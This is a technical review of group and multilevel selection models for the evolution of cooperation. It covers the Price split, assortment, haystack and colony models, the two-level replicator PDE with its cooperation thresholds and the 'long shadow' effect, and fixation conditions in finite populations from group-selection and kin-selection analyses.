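The positive term is between-group selection and the negative term is within-group selection. In random groups of four with b = 1 and c = 0.2, these terms are 0.20p(1 − p) and −0.15p(1 − p). If F stays constant, bF − c has the same sign at every p, so cooperators either take over or disappear.

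Assortment can also operate inside a group. In *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019), individuals in large groups play in pairs, meeting their own type with probability r and a random group member otherwise. In the donation game, this changes the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors in the same group from −c to rb − c, so cooperators earn more than defectors when rb > c. Assortment can also change which groups have the highest average payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a well-mixed group does best when five sixths of its members cooperate. Once r reaches (S + T − 2R)/(S + T − R − P), which is one third here, a group does best when all its members cooperate.

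### The two groups of a hundred over twenty generations

With the fitness rule w = 1 + Z − 0.2z, how the overall share of cooperators in the two groups of 100 changes depends on whether and how the groups re-form between generations. The table shows this share over time when the groups never mix, when everyone forms new groups of 100 at random after each generation, and when new groups form with F held at 0.36.

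| Generation | Never mixed | Mixed at random | F kept at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 49.5% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 46.1% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 60.2% | 39.2% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 22.9% | 74.8% |
| 15 | 35.0% | 10.9% | 83.1% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 4.4% | 88.9% |

Random mixing lowers F to 0.01, below the threshold of 0.2, so cooperation declines as soon as the groups mix. Without mixing, F stays above the threshold until the fifth generation, when it falls from 0.24 to 0.18. The more cooperative group then contains 86% of the population, and the overall share of cooperators falls from that generation on.

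A simulated biofilm in *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012) follows the same course. Cooperation increases overall while declining locally, but after 14 generations it declines overall too. If each cell interacts with the whole biofilm instead of its neighbours, cooperation declines from the start.

### Groups that last several generations

In Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964, the mice in a haystack breed for several generations before they disperse and mix. Docile mice lose out to aggressive ones in the same haystack, but an entirely docile haystack sends out more mice. A single fertilised female founds each haystack, so the colony starts with four copies of the gene, two from her and two from her mate. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one copy was aggressive, the aggressive gene would completely replace the docile one before the mice dispersed. ProSocial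 World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) criticises this assumption.

This makes it very hard for docility to spread. If half the gene copies in the population are docile and mice mate at random, only one haystack in sixteen is entirely docile. That haystack must send out more than 15 times as many mice as each of the others to increase the share of docile genes. Wilson thought Maynard Smith wrongly believed that an altruistic trait must take over some groups completely before selection between groups could favour it.

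A longer stay can also help cooperators. Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, show that altruism with a net cost can spread without any bias in how groups form, provided they last more than one generation. Suppose that n founders meet at random and the benefit b goes only to others. Altruists lose c in the first generation, because r is zero. If the founders have large families that stay together, two members of the next generation have about a 1/n chance of sharing a parent, so r rises to about 1/n. When selection is weak, altruists therefore change by about b/n − c in each later generation. Over T generations, they come out ahead roughly when

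(T − 1)b/n > Tc.

For two founders and two generations, b must be more than 4c.

This approximation ignores the gradual takeover of mixed groups by defectors, so it overstates the benefit of long stays for cooperation. Powers, Penn and Watson (2011), in *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, note that existing theory predicts the largest effect when groups last an intermediate number of generations. In their own model, groups last five generations and individuals inherit a preference for the number of founders. When group members play a Prisoner's Dilemma, reducing the number of founders increases cooperation only once there are six or fewer.

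Powers and colleagues started their populations with a preference for groups of 20. The preference drifted in both directions until mutation produced individuals that preferred groups of about five or fewer. Very small groups then took over, and almost everyone cooperated. Small groups succeeded because the preference for them became associated with cooperation. When they broke this association by drawing each group's behaviours from the whole population, neither cooperation nor the preference for small groups evolved.

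They also tried the Snowdrift game, in which payoffs rank as in the Hawk-Dove game and about 17% of individuals cooperate even in groups of 20. With these payoffs, small cooperative groups could evolve from a much wider range of starting sizes. This helps explain how cooperation began, because the population does not have to start with groups that already favour cooperation.

### When benefits do not add up

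In the linear public good, switching from defection to cooperation changes an individual's own payoff by b/n − c whatever the others do. Van Veelen's *The replicator dynamics with n players and population structure* (2011) calls this property equal gains from switching and extends the replicator equation to games without it. The equation is still dp/dt = p(1 − p)(π_C − π_D), but each average payoff now depends on how often individuals of that type are in each possible group. Inclusive fitness correctly gives the direction and speed of change when gains are equal and r is constant, but its prediction can be wrong when gains are unequal.

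The reason is that r describes only pairs of group members. Take groups of three in a population with half cooperators, and compare a linear public good (b = 0.75, c = 0.2) with a hunt that needs all three members. Each hunter pays 0.2, and a successful hunt gives each member 0.6. The table gives the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors:

| Composition of the groups | Linear good | Hunt needing all three |
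|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Three quarters have two cooperators, the rest none | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Three quarters have one cooperator, the rest three | +0.05 | +0.10 |

In every row, r is zero and F is one third, so the linear good gives the same result each time. The result of the hunt, however, depends on the fraction of cooperators in groups of three cooperators, which is a quarter in random groups, zero in the next row and a half in the last. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) makes the same point about nonlinear public goods, whose analysis requires the probability of every group composition.

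*Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2002) gives a simple test for which type takes over when groups form at random. Defectors take over if an individual would get a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the other members of its group do. Cooperators take over if cooperating would always give the higher payoff, even though they do worse than defectors in the same group.

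Their example is a tandem bicycle contest in which the two winning riders share a $20 prize. Special shoes cost $1, and each rider who wears them adds 50 percentage points to the pair's chance of winning. Two riders with the shoes expect $9 each, and two without them expect nothing. In a mixed pair, the rider with the shoes expects $4 and the other expects $5. Buying shoes adds $4 to a rider's own expected payoff whatever the partner does, so buyers take over when pairs form at random.

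Sometimes the better choice depends on what the other group members do. In the three-member hunt, hunting is the better choice only if both other members hunt, so in randomly formed groups hunters spread only if they start above about 58% of the population. In the Hawk-Dove game, the two types coexist, as they do in a single well-mixed group.

### One model in two descriptions

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also show how to translate between a model that assigns fitness only to individuals and one that assigns it to groups. For a group with i cooperators, let α be the fitness of a cooperator and β that of a defector. The same information is contained in the group's total number of offspring, M, and the cooperators' share of them, φ:

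M = iα + (n − i)β and φ = iα/M.

In the other direction, in a mixed group,

α = φM/i and β = (1 − φ)M/(n − i).

In the 80% group, for example, α is 1.6 and β is 1.8, so the group leaves 164 offspring, of which 78.0% are cooperators. We can recover the individual fitnesses from the number of offspring and the percentage that are cooperators.

Some facts are easier to see in one description than in the other. M shows whether cooperation makes a group more productive, while the test for random groups compares α with β directly. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith therefore recommend switching between the two. Sober and Wilson had accepted that individual fitnesses give the right predictions but insisted that only the multilevel description captures the causes. Being able to translate between the descriptions does not refute them, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith leave causes aside.

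The brain worm, a parasite, shows why switching is useful. Its larvae pass from snails to ants, and one larva may sacrifice itself by forming a cyst in the ant's brain. The ant then climbs a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it and become the other larvae's new host.

In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's simplified version, a snail picks up three parasites at random, each doubles, and an ant swallows all six. If the group contains any altruists, one altruist dies and the other five larvae survive. If there are none, each larva has a 10% chance of surviving. In random groups of six, altruists could not spread, because a lone altruist would always die. But doubling gives every altruist at least one copy of itself in the group, so when altruists are rare, half of them die, compared with 90% of selfish larvae in groups without altruists.

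We can get the same result by counting the surviving descendants of the three original parasites, which did come together at random. A lone altruist leaves one survivor on average, whereas a parasite in an entirely selfish group leaves 0.2. Doubling therefore looks like assortment if we count larvae in the ant, and like a change in payoffs if we count parasites in the snail. Either way, altruists spread when rare but do not take over, and with these numbers they settle at about 40% of the population.

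### Groups that grow, merge or come into conflict

The models so far treat a group's output as the result of a single round of reproduction. In Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, an average of n₀ microbes found each colony at random. Colonies with more cooperators grow faster, while cooperators grow more slowly than free-riders in the same colony. After a time T all the colonies merge and the cycle begins again. Just after the colonies form, the overall share of cooperators changes in proportion to

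[g/n₀ − c(1 + gp)]p(1 − p),

where g is the growth advantage that cooperators give their colony and c is the fraction by which cooperating slows an individual's growth. This resembles the comparison of b/n with c, except that the cost rises with p because it is a fraction of a faster growth rate.

The early advantage disappears as colonies fill up and stop growing, while free-riders continue to gain inside them. If the colonies stay apart for a very long time, free-riders take over nearly every mixed colony, and cooperation survives mainly in colonies founded only by cooperators. With g = 10 and c = 0.1, these all-cooperator colonies end up 9.9 times as large as colonies of free-riders. If colonies have five founders on average, cooperators then take over only if they start above about 61% of the population.

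Melbinger and colleagues find other outcomes when cycles are shorter. With four founders and T = 1.5, cooperators take over from any starting share. With six founders and T = 1.8, they coexist with free-riders. With four founders and T = 5.5, the population reaches either coexistence or full cooperation, depending on the starting share of cooperators. Other combinations leave only free-riders.

Group size can also respond to cooperation. In the model of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, the spread of free-riders reduces the supply of the public good and the population shrinks. This increases the variance between groups that cooperators need, and some groups contain only cooperators. These groups grow larger and restore the population, until free-riders spread again.

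Selection between groups can also take the form of conflict. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, combine strong selection inside groups with conflicts that break out between groups with a set probability. Groups of 20 play a public goods game in which contributing lowers a player's own net payoff. Individuals can use any of 27 strategies that adjust their contribution in response to the group's average.

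In Zhang and Perc's model, contributions start at half of what people have, fall below 10% within 20 generations and then rise to about 80%. One strategy eventually makes up about 90% of the population. It contributes nothing when the group's average contribution is low, which protects it from free-riders, but a group whose members all use it can reach full contribution. More frequent conflict raises contributions, while larger groups and a higher migration rate lower them. When the model included only strategies that ignore others' contributions, contributions stayed near zero unless selection within groups was weak.

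## The replicator equation for individuals and groups together

When groups dissolve every generation and re-form by a fixed rule, the overall share of cooperators is enough to predict the next generation. But many groups last longer. A virus, for example, can go through many generations inside one patient, who may then pass a similar mixture of strains to somebody else. To predict how such a population changes, we need to know how many groups have each composition.

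In *Probabilistic methods for multiscale evolutionary dynamics* (2013), Luo introduced a model that tracks this, and published it in *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2014). The model has a fixed number of groups, all the same size. When an individual reproduces, its offspring is of the same type and replaces a randomly chosen member of the same group. When a group reproduces, an exact copy of it replaces a randomly chosen group. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators, and groups reproduce faster the more cooperators they contain.

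Luo and Mattingly (2015), in *Scaling Limits of a Model for Selection at Two Scales*, represent each group as a ball in an urn numbered by how many cooperators the group has. The ball moves down one urn when a defector replaces a cooperator and up one when a cooperator replaces a defector. When a group copies itself, a ball disappears from one of the urns and a new one appears in the parent's urn. Competition between groups can therefore add balls only to urns that already contain some.

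Luo gave defectors a constant advantage. In *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018), Cooney made the reproduction rates of both individuals and groups depend on payoffs in a game. An individual with payoff π reproduces at the rate 1 + w_I π, and a group reproduces at the rate Λ(1 + w_G G), where G is the average payoff of its members. The constants w_I and w_G measure how strongly payoffs affect reproduction at each level, and Λ measures how often groups reproduce compared with individuals.

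### The limit of many large groups

In a group of n, one replacement changes the share of cooperators x by only 1/n. If n is large, these small random steps average out, and x follows the replicator equation for a single group. If there are also very many groups, the fraction of them that copy themselves in a short period becomes predictable too. Luo and Mattingly prove that the random process then approaches a deterministic equation. In the version that Cooney uses for games, it is

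∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)π(x)f] + λf[G(x) − Ḡ].

Here f(t, x) is the density of groups with a share x of cooperators at time t. The area under f between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, for example, is the fraction of groups with between 40% and 50% cooperators. The function π(x) = π_D(x) − π_C(x) is a defector's payoff advantage over a cooperator in the same group, and Ḡ is the average of G over all groups.

The term with the derivative describes competition inside groups. Each group's share of cooperators falls at the rate x(1 − x)π(x), so x(1 − x)π(x)f is the flow of groups past x toward lower values. The density at x rises if more groups arrive from above than leave.

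The other term describes competition between groups. Groups whose average payoff exceeds Ḡ become more common, and the rest become rarer. The constant λ = Λw_G/w_I is the relative strength of between-group selection. Slow group reproduction does not by itself make λ small, although Maynard Smith and Williams had argued that groups reproduce too slowly to keep up with selection among individuals. If groups reproduce a hundred times less often than individuals (Λ = 0.01), λ is still 1 when payoffs affect group reproduction a hundred times more strongly than individual reproduction. One unit of time in the equation is 1/w_I individual lifetimes, or about a hundred generations when w_I = 0.01.

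### The Price split inside the equation

To find how the overall share of cooperators p changes, we multiply the equation by x and integrate from 0 to 1. Integrating the first term by parts leaves −E[x(1 − x)π(x)], because x(1 − x) is zero at both ends. The second term becomes λ times E[xG] − E[x]E[G], which is a covariance. The result is

dp/dt = −E[x(1 − x)π(x)] + λCov(x, G).

With λ = 1, this is the continuous-time Price split derived earlier.

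In Luo's model the two parts also correspond to different events. Individual births cannot make a group larger, because each newcomer replaces another member, and only the copying of groups changes how common each composition is. Members of a group therefore compete for a fixed number of places. Thies and Watson found that the Price split matches the causes under this kind of competition, so the usual doubts about reading its parts as separate processes do not apply here.

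But the equation for p is not enough to predict p. In the donation game, π(x) is c and G(x) is (b − c)x, so

dp/dt = −c(p − M₂) + λ(b − c)(M₂ − p²),

where M₂ is the average of x². Take b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1, and suppose that half of all individuals cooperate. If every group is half cooperators, M₂ is 0.25 and p falls at a rate of 0.25. If half the groups contain only cooperators and the other half only defectors, M₂ is 0.5 and p rises at a rate of 0.5. We could derive a similar equation for M₂, but it would contain the average of x³, whose equation would contain the average of x⁴, and so on without end. The full distribution f contains all of these averages, which is why the two-level equation is dynamically sufficient and the equation for p is not.

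We can also write the change in terms of F, the share of trait variance that lies between groups:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[λ(b − c)F − c(1 − F)].

When λ = 1, cooperation increases if bF > c, as in the models where groups re-formed every generation. In those models the rule for forming groups determined F, but here F changes as the groups change.

In *A simple model of group selection* (2014), van Veelen, Luo and Simon argue that inclusive fitness cannot reproduce every model of group selection. One of their objections is that relatedness would need a different definition for every value of the model's parameters. The donation game shows how this might happen. If F = 1/3, cooperation increases when b > 2c at λ = 2, but only when b > 5c at λ = 0.5. To write both conditions as rb > c, we would have to set r to 1/2 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, even though the groups are equally mixed. But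 if we measure the benefit in offspring instead, a cooperator gives its group a total benefit of c + λ(b − c), and F can serve as relatedness for every λ.

Their other objection is harder to avoid. They solve a differential equation to find how the population changes over time, and show that we cannot find this from inclusive fitness. In the donation game, too, Hamilton's rule gives the direction of change at any moment if we know F, but we need the distribution of groups to find later values of F.

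### Solving the donation game

At a steady state, the flow of groups towards defection must balance the copying of cooperative groups at every x. For the donation game this means

d/dx[cx(1 − x)f] = λ(b − c)(p − x)f.

Writing K for λ(b − c)/c and solving for f gives

f(x) ∝ x^(K − θ − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1), with θ = K(1 − p).

This is a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can be flat, rise in a hump or pile up at the ends. Rearranging the formula for θ gives the share of cooperators at the steady state:

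p = 1 − cθ/[λ(b − c)].

There is a steady state for every θ between 0 and K, and Luo and Mattingly prove that the initial distribution determines which one the population reaches. The fraction of initial groups with less than a small share ε of defectors is proportional to ε^θ, so a larger θ means that fewer groups start near full cooperation. If all compositions are equally common at the start, θ is 1 and a tenth of the groups have more than 90% cooperators. With an initial density of 2(1 − x), θ is 2 and a hundredth of them do.

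Cooperation survives only if λ(b − c) is greater than cθ. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, both exponents in the Beta distribution are zero, so the steady state is flat and mean cooperation is one half. We can check this by setting f = 1 everywhere, which makes the within-group term 1 − 2x and the between-group term 2(x − 0.5). These add up to zero. F is then one third, so bF equals c, as it must when the share of cooperators is constant.

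The table gives the long-run share of cooperators for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Strength of between-group selection (λ) | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 85% |

Cooperation can take a long time to disappear. Luo and Mattingly give the full solution for a population that starts with all group compositions equally common. With b = 3, c = 1 and no competition between groups, cooperators fall from 50% to 0.04% after 10 units of time. At the threshold of λ = 0.5, they are still at 10% after 10 units and at 1% after 100. Someone who saw only part of this slower decline could easily mistake it for a stable level of cooperation.

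### Why the most cooperative groups decide the outcome

The outcome depends on only a small part of the initial distribution because neither process in the model can produce a group with a larger share of cooperators than the most cooperative group already there. Selection inside groups lowers a group's share of cooperators, and copying a group leaves its share unchanged. Every group that is half cooperators at a late date is therefore descended from one that started with almost no defectors.

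In groups where the share of defectors is below a small value ε, that share grows at the rate c, so groups that are below ε at time t must have started below εe^(−ct). By the definition of θ, the fraction of groups that started that low shrinks at the rate cθ. If nearly all the other groups consist of defectors, these cooperative groups multiply by copying at the rate λ(b − c). They can persist only if λ(b − c) exceeds cθ, which is the threshold.

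If even a tiny fraction of the groups contain no defectors, θ is zero and cooperators take over completely for any λ above zero. If the initial groups are spread evenly between 0% and 99.9% cooperators, defectors take over however large λ is.

Luo and Mattingly point out that in the second case, a population close to complete defection can still move very far from it before returning. For example, suppose 99% of the groups contain only defectors and the other 1% have 99.9% cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1. The share of cooperators in the whole population rises from 1% to about 92% in 4 units of time, because the cooperative groups replace nearly all the others. By then defectors have begun to spread inside the cooperative groups, and after 10 units cooperators are down to about 4%. The two groups of a hundred went through a similar but much smaller rise and fall when they never mixed.

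### The threshold for other games

Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, extend the threshold to any smooth functions π(x) and G(x) for which defectors always have the advantage inside groups and an all-cooperator group does better than an all-defector group. Cooperation survives if

λ[G(1) − G(0)] > θπ(1).

The argument about groups with very few defectors also explains this formula. In such groups, defectors spread at rate π(1), and all-cooperator groups have an advantage of G(1) − G(0) over all-defector groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is λ = θ(T − R)/(R − P). With the payoffs from *Biological Altruism* (T = 20, R = 11, P = 5, S = 0), it is 1.5θ. The payoff S to a cooperator facing a defector affects how fast cooperators decline in mixed groups, but not the threshold.

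Earlier proofs applied only to games simple enough for the single-group equation to have an explicit solution. Cooney and Mori do not need an explicit solution because each group spends most of its time close to full cooperation or full defection, so the rates at those two ends determine the long-run growth.

They also consider initial distributions that have no single θ, because the groups thin out faster over some ranges near full cooperation than over others. Above a threshold set by the smallest effective θ, cooperation survives in that its share keeps returning above some positive level, but the population never settles at a steady state with a mixture of groups. Below the threshold, defectors take over as before.

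In the Hawk-Dove game, weak competition between groups leaves every group at the mixture of hawks and doves where both have the same payoff. Cooney shows that competition above a threshold can maintain more doves than this. We can find the threshold by the same reasoning as before, replacing the all-defector group with a group at that mixture. With the earlier payoffs of T = 4, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −1, groups settle at one third doves and an average payoff of 2/3. An all-dove group has an average payoff of 2, and a hawk in it gets 2 more than a dove. Competition between groups therefore increases the number of doves if λ exceeds 2θ/(2 − 2/3), or 1.5θ.

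The Stag Hunt has no such threshold. Cooney finds that any amount of competition between groups lets cooperators take over, provided some groups start with enough cooperators to move to full cooperation without selection between groups. These groups outcompete the others in the long run.

### When a mixed group does best

The same balance determines the average payoff at a steady state. Groups with very few defectors are copied more than average by λ[G(1) − Ḡ] and lose ground to defectors at the rate θπ(1). Setting these equal gives

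Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ.

However large λ is, the population's average payoff cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group. This limit doesn't matter if all-cooperator groups do best. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma where T + S exceeds 2R, groups with some defectors do better, so the population cannot reach the highest average payoff possible for a group.

Cooney and Mori illustrate this with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1. The average payoff in a group is then G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x². It is highest, at 2.5625, when 75% of the members cooperate, and falls to 2.5 when all of them do. As λ increases, the steady state concentrates around groups with 50% cooperators, the other composition with a payoff of 2.5. Strong competition between groups therefore leaves the population with a third fewer cooperators than the best group has. In a 2018 article, Cooney found the same 75% optimum and 50% limit, and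 called the effect the long shadow of lower-level selection.

This happens because a group's payoff changes as defectors spread in it. In a group that starts with very few defectors, the payoff rises above 2.5, peaks at 75% cooperators, and returns to 2.5 at 50%. Until then the group's payoff is above average, so it leaves more and more copies, which go through the same changes. Below 50% cooperators, the copies do worse than average and disappear quickly. The number of groups is therefore greatest near 50%.

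The population could do better only if groups stayed at 75% cooperators, and nothing in the model keeps them there. If the average payoff rose above 2.5 for long, nearly all-cooperator groups would copy themselves less than average and die out, and they are the only source of new groups with 75% cooperators. The shadow therefore results from both the incentive to defect and the way the model supplies cooperative groups. This argument would not apply to a population in which some other process restored cooperators to groups.

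The loss in payoff is small in this example, because 2.5 is only slightly below the maximum, but it can be much larger. If all-cooperator groups did no better than all-defector groups, G(1) − G(0) would be zero and no amount of competition between groups could preserve cooperation, even if mixed groups did far better than either. This cannot happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where R is greater than P, but it could happen in an early cell that needed two different genes to reproduce well.

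Cooney and Mori also let different groups play different games. The game that takes over is the one with the largest value of λG(1) − θπ(1), provided that cooperation can survive in it. Suppose that θ = 1 and that some groups play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, while others play one with b = 5 and c = 2. Full cooperation gives a payoff of 2 in the first game and 3 in the second. At λ = 0.8, λG(1) − θπ(1) is 0.6 for the first game and 0.4 for the second, so the first takes over despite its lower payoff, because its players gain less by defecting. The second game takes over once λ is greater than 1.

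### Assortment, reciprocity and punishment inside groups

Groups can also contain mechanisms that make defection less attractive. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* combines such mechanisms with the two-level equation. In the donation game, assortment r inside groups reduces the defectors' advantage to c − rb but leaves the group's average payoff at (b − c)x, so the threshold becomes

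λ(b − c) > θ(c − rb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, assortment of r = 0.2 lowers the threshold for λ from 0.5 to 0.2. Cooperation can then survive even when neither r nor λ would be high enough alone.

Assortment also weakens the shadow. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a well-mixed group does best with five sixths cooperators (T = 7, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the steady states concentrate around two thirds cooperators when λ is very large. Assortment raises this fraction to 2/[3(1 − r)]. The fraction reaches 1 at r = 1/3, where all-cooperator groups begin to do best, so the shadow disappears.

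Under reciprocity, a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and then refuses to help it. The threshold is λ(b − c) > θ(c − qb), which has the same form as the rule for assortment. But a lone cooperator still does worse than the defectors around it, because it has no other cooperators to exchange help with. If qb exceeds c, only groups with many cooperators can keep defectors out. This turns the donation game into a kind of Stag Hunt, so even weak competition between groups can spread cooperation through the whole population.

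Altruistic punishers give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson used simulations of cultural evolution to suggest that punishment and contests between pairs of groups could together promote cooperation when neither could alone. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) expresses this idea as a two-level equation, in which individuals within groups follow a replicator equation and conflicts between pairs of groups depend on the difference in their average payoffs.

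A simple example shows why punishment might help. Suppose all cooperators punish, so that each defector loses h times the group's share of cooperators, and each cooperator loses k times the group's share of defectors. In a group with hardly any defectors, a defector's advantage is c − h, and k has no effect because there is almost nobody to punish. The threshold condition is therefore λ(b − c) > θ(c − h). With b = 3, c = 1, h = 0.5 and θ = 1, punishment lowers the threshold for λ from 0.5 to 0.25, whatever the value of k. This result is optimistic in one respect, since it leaves out individuals who cooperate but don't punish. They would outcompete punishers wherever there were defectors to punish.

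### Contests between pairs of groups

In Luo's model, a group's rate of reproduction depends only on its own members. If groups compete in pairs, it also depends on the opponent. Suppose pairs of groups meet at random and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. If a group's chance of winning rises in proportion to the difference between the two groups' average payoffs, its average chance of winning over all opponents depends only on G(x) − Ḡ. The equation is then the same as before, apart from the scale of λ.

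The result changes if small differences in payoff decide contests. At the extreme, the group with the higher average payoff always wins. Let λ now be the rate at which a group that beats every opponent multiplies. Solving the equation for the donation game shows that cooperators take over completely if λ is greater than cθ and disappear if it is smaller. The size of b no longer matters as long as it exceeds c.

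The two forms of group competition have different effects once cooperation is common. When success is proportional to payoff, a group of nearly all cooperators has little advantage over slightly worse groups, and defectors can persist. When the better group always wins, a group with 1% defectors beats one with 2% as surely as it beats a group of defectors. To predict how much cooperation to expect above the threshold, we therefore also need to know how groups compete.

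### How far the assumptions matter

Exact copying is a strong assumption. When a real group splits or sends out founders, the new groups are usually samples of the old one and may differ from it by chance. These differences could hurt cooperation by breaking up the best groups, or help it by producing some daughter groups with more cooperators than their parent, which the two-level equation rules out.

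The equation also leaves out mutation and migration. Adding even a little of either changes its conclusions, because strictly speaking no value of λ can then sustain cooperation by selection between groups. Suppose that one offspring in a thousand of each type is of the other type. No group can then remain free of defectors, and every group moves towards the same composition, which for c = 1 is about 0.1% cooperators. Copying the better groups can delay this but not prevent it, since there is soon almost no difference between groups to select on. Migration from the population at large similarly brings defectors into the most cooperative groups, whose share of cooperators then falls steadily towards zero.

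This result comes from treating groups as infinitely large, so it does not mean that rare mutation or migration destroys cooperation in real populations. With c = 1, a group that is half cooperators after 20 units of time must have started with about two defectors per billion members. A group of a thousand with any defectors has at least one per thousand, so after about seven units of time the equation relies on groups that could not have existed. The steady states for θ above zero depend on this endless supply of groups made up almost entirely of cooperators.

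In a finite group, cooperators can also replace the last defector by chance, making the group fully cooperative again. Luo and Mattingly note that without mutation, a finite population eventually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, but if the groups are large and numerous, they expect it to stay close to the Beta distribution for a long time before then.

The threshold is hard to apply to data because it depends on θ. To estimate θ, a biologist would have to know how common groups with 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% defectors were at the start, and samples of real groups are rarely large enough to show this. In the table for b = 3 and c = 1, the long-run share of cooperators at λ = 2 rises from 25% to 75% as θ falls from 3 to 1. The qualitative results are safer to use, especially the result that the temptation to defect in a mostly cooperative group matters more than the temptation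 in a mixed one. A numerical prediction would need a model with finite groups and a definite rule for how new groups form.

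## Finite populations, splitting groups and local competition

In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually takes over, so theorists usually calculate the fixation probability, the chance that a single individual's descendants take over. In a population of N individuals whose differences do not affect reproduction, each has a chance of 1/N. Selection favours cooperation in this sense if a lone cooperator among defectors has a chance greater than 1/N.

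### Groups that split when they are full

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model with m groups of up to n individuals. Individuals get payoffs from a donation game with the other members of their group. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The offspring joins its parent's group. If this takes the group above n, then with a small probability q its members divide at random into two groups, and a randomly chosen group dies out to keep the number of groups at m. If the overfull group doesn't split, a random member of it dies. The model has no separate rule for group reproduction, and cooperative groups split more often because their members reproduce faster.

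If q is very small, each group comes to contain only one type long before it splits. The descendants of a lone cooperator must therefore take over its own group first and then replace the other groups. Let fitness be 1 + s times the payoff, where s is small. Inside the group, a defector's payoff is higher than a cooperator's by c + b/(n − 1), and the chance that the cooperator's descendants take over is about

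(1/n)[1 − s((n − 1)c + b)/2].

There is then one cooperative group among m. Its members earn b − c more than the defectors elsewhere, and the chance that it replaces all the others is about

(1/m)[1 + s(b − c)(m − 1)/2].

The product of the two is greater than 1/(nm), the chance without selection, if (b − c)(m − 1) is greater than (n − 1)c + b. Rearranging gives

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2),

which for many groups is close to b/c > 1 + n/m.

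In a population of 20 groups of ten, with b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.01, a single cooperator's descendants take over their group with a probability of 0.094, slightly below the 0.1 expected without selection. A cooperative group then replaces the other 19 with a probability of 0.0595, compared with 0.05 without selection. The overall chance that cooperators take over the population is 0.0056 instead of 0.005, so selection favours cooperation. For this population, b/c must be above 1.56 for that to happen.

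Small groups help cooperators because cooperators need fewer steps against selection to take over a small group. Having many groups helps because the advantage of cooperative groups then acts over more replacements. With only two groups, no benefit is large enough. For the two groups of a hundred, for example, b − c is always less than 99c + b.

Migration makes cooperation harder. If each newborn moves to a random group with a small probability μ, the condition for many large groups becomes

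b/c > 1 + n/m + μ/q.

The effect of migration depends on how often individuals migrate compared with how often full groups split. In the population of 20 groups of ten, setting μ equal to q raises the exact threshold from 1.56 to 2.68.

These formulas hold only when selection is weak and groups rarely split. Strong selection can make the first stage nearly impossible. If defectors reproduce 20% faster than cooperators in the same group, a lone cooperator's descendants take over a group of ten about 4% of the time, but a group of 50 only about once in 45,000 times. If groups split often, many still contain both types when they split, so the two stages overlap.

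### The same result from kin selection

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was an appropriate interpretation of their model and suggested that somebody try to derive the result using kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, did so and obtained exactly the same condition, including the version with migration. They calculated how a small increase in helping changes the fixation probability at each stage. Within a group, only helping's effect on the actor's own fitness matters, and it is negative. Between groups, the effect on the other members also counts, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. Relatedness is 1 at this stage because all members of a group descend from a single ancestor by the time the group splits or receives a migrant.

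Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle to one more typical of kin selection theory. All adults reproduce at once and die. Each group produces daughter groups in proportion to its average fecundity, and these compete across the whole population for m places. Individuals then migrate with probability μ. If there are many groups and little migration, helping spreads when

b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nμ.

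This is the earlier condition with 2nμ in place of μ/q. Lehmann and colleagues call both quantities the effective number of migrants and expect the formula to hold for many other life cycles, as long as groups compete at random. The result therefore depends less on rare splitting than it seems to in the original derivation.

In the second life cycle, relatedness is below 1 and falls as migration increases. Two members of a group can be related only if neither has just migrated, which has a probability of (1 − μ)². They then have the same parent with probability 1/n, and otherwise their parents were two different members of one group. With very many groups, this gives

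r = (1 − μ)²/[n − (n − 1)(1 − μ)²],

and, if selection is weak, helping spreads when rb > c. For groups of ten, b/c has to exceed 1.10 if 0.5% of individuals migrate, 2.08 if 5% do, and 6.6 if 20% do.

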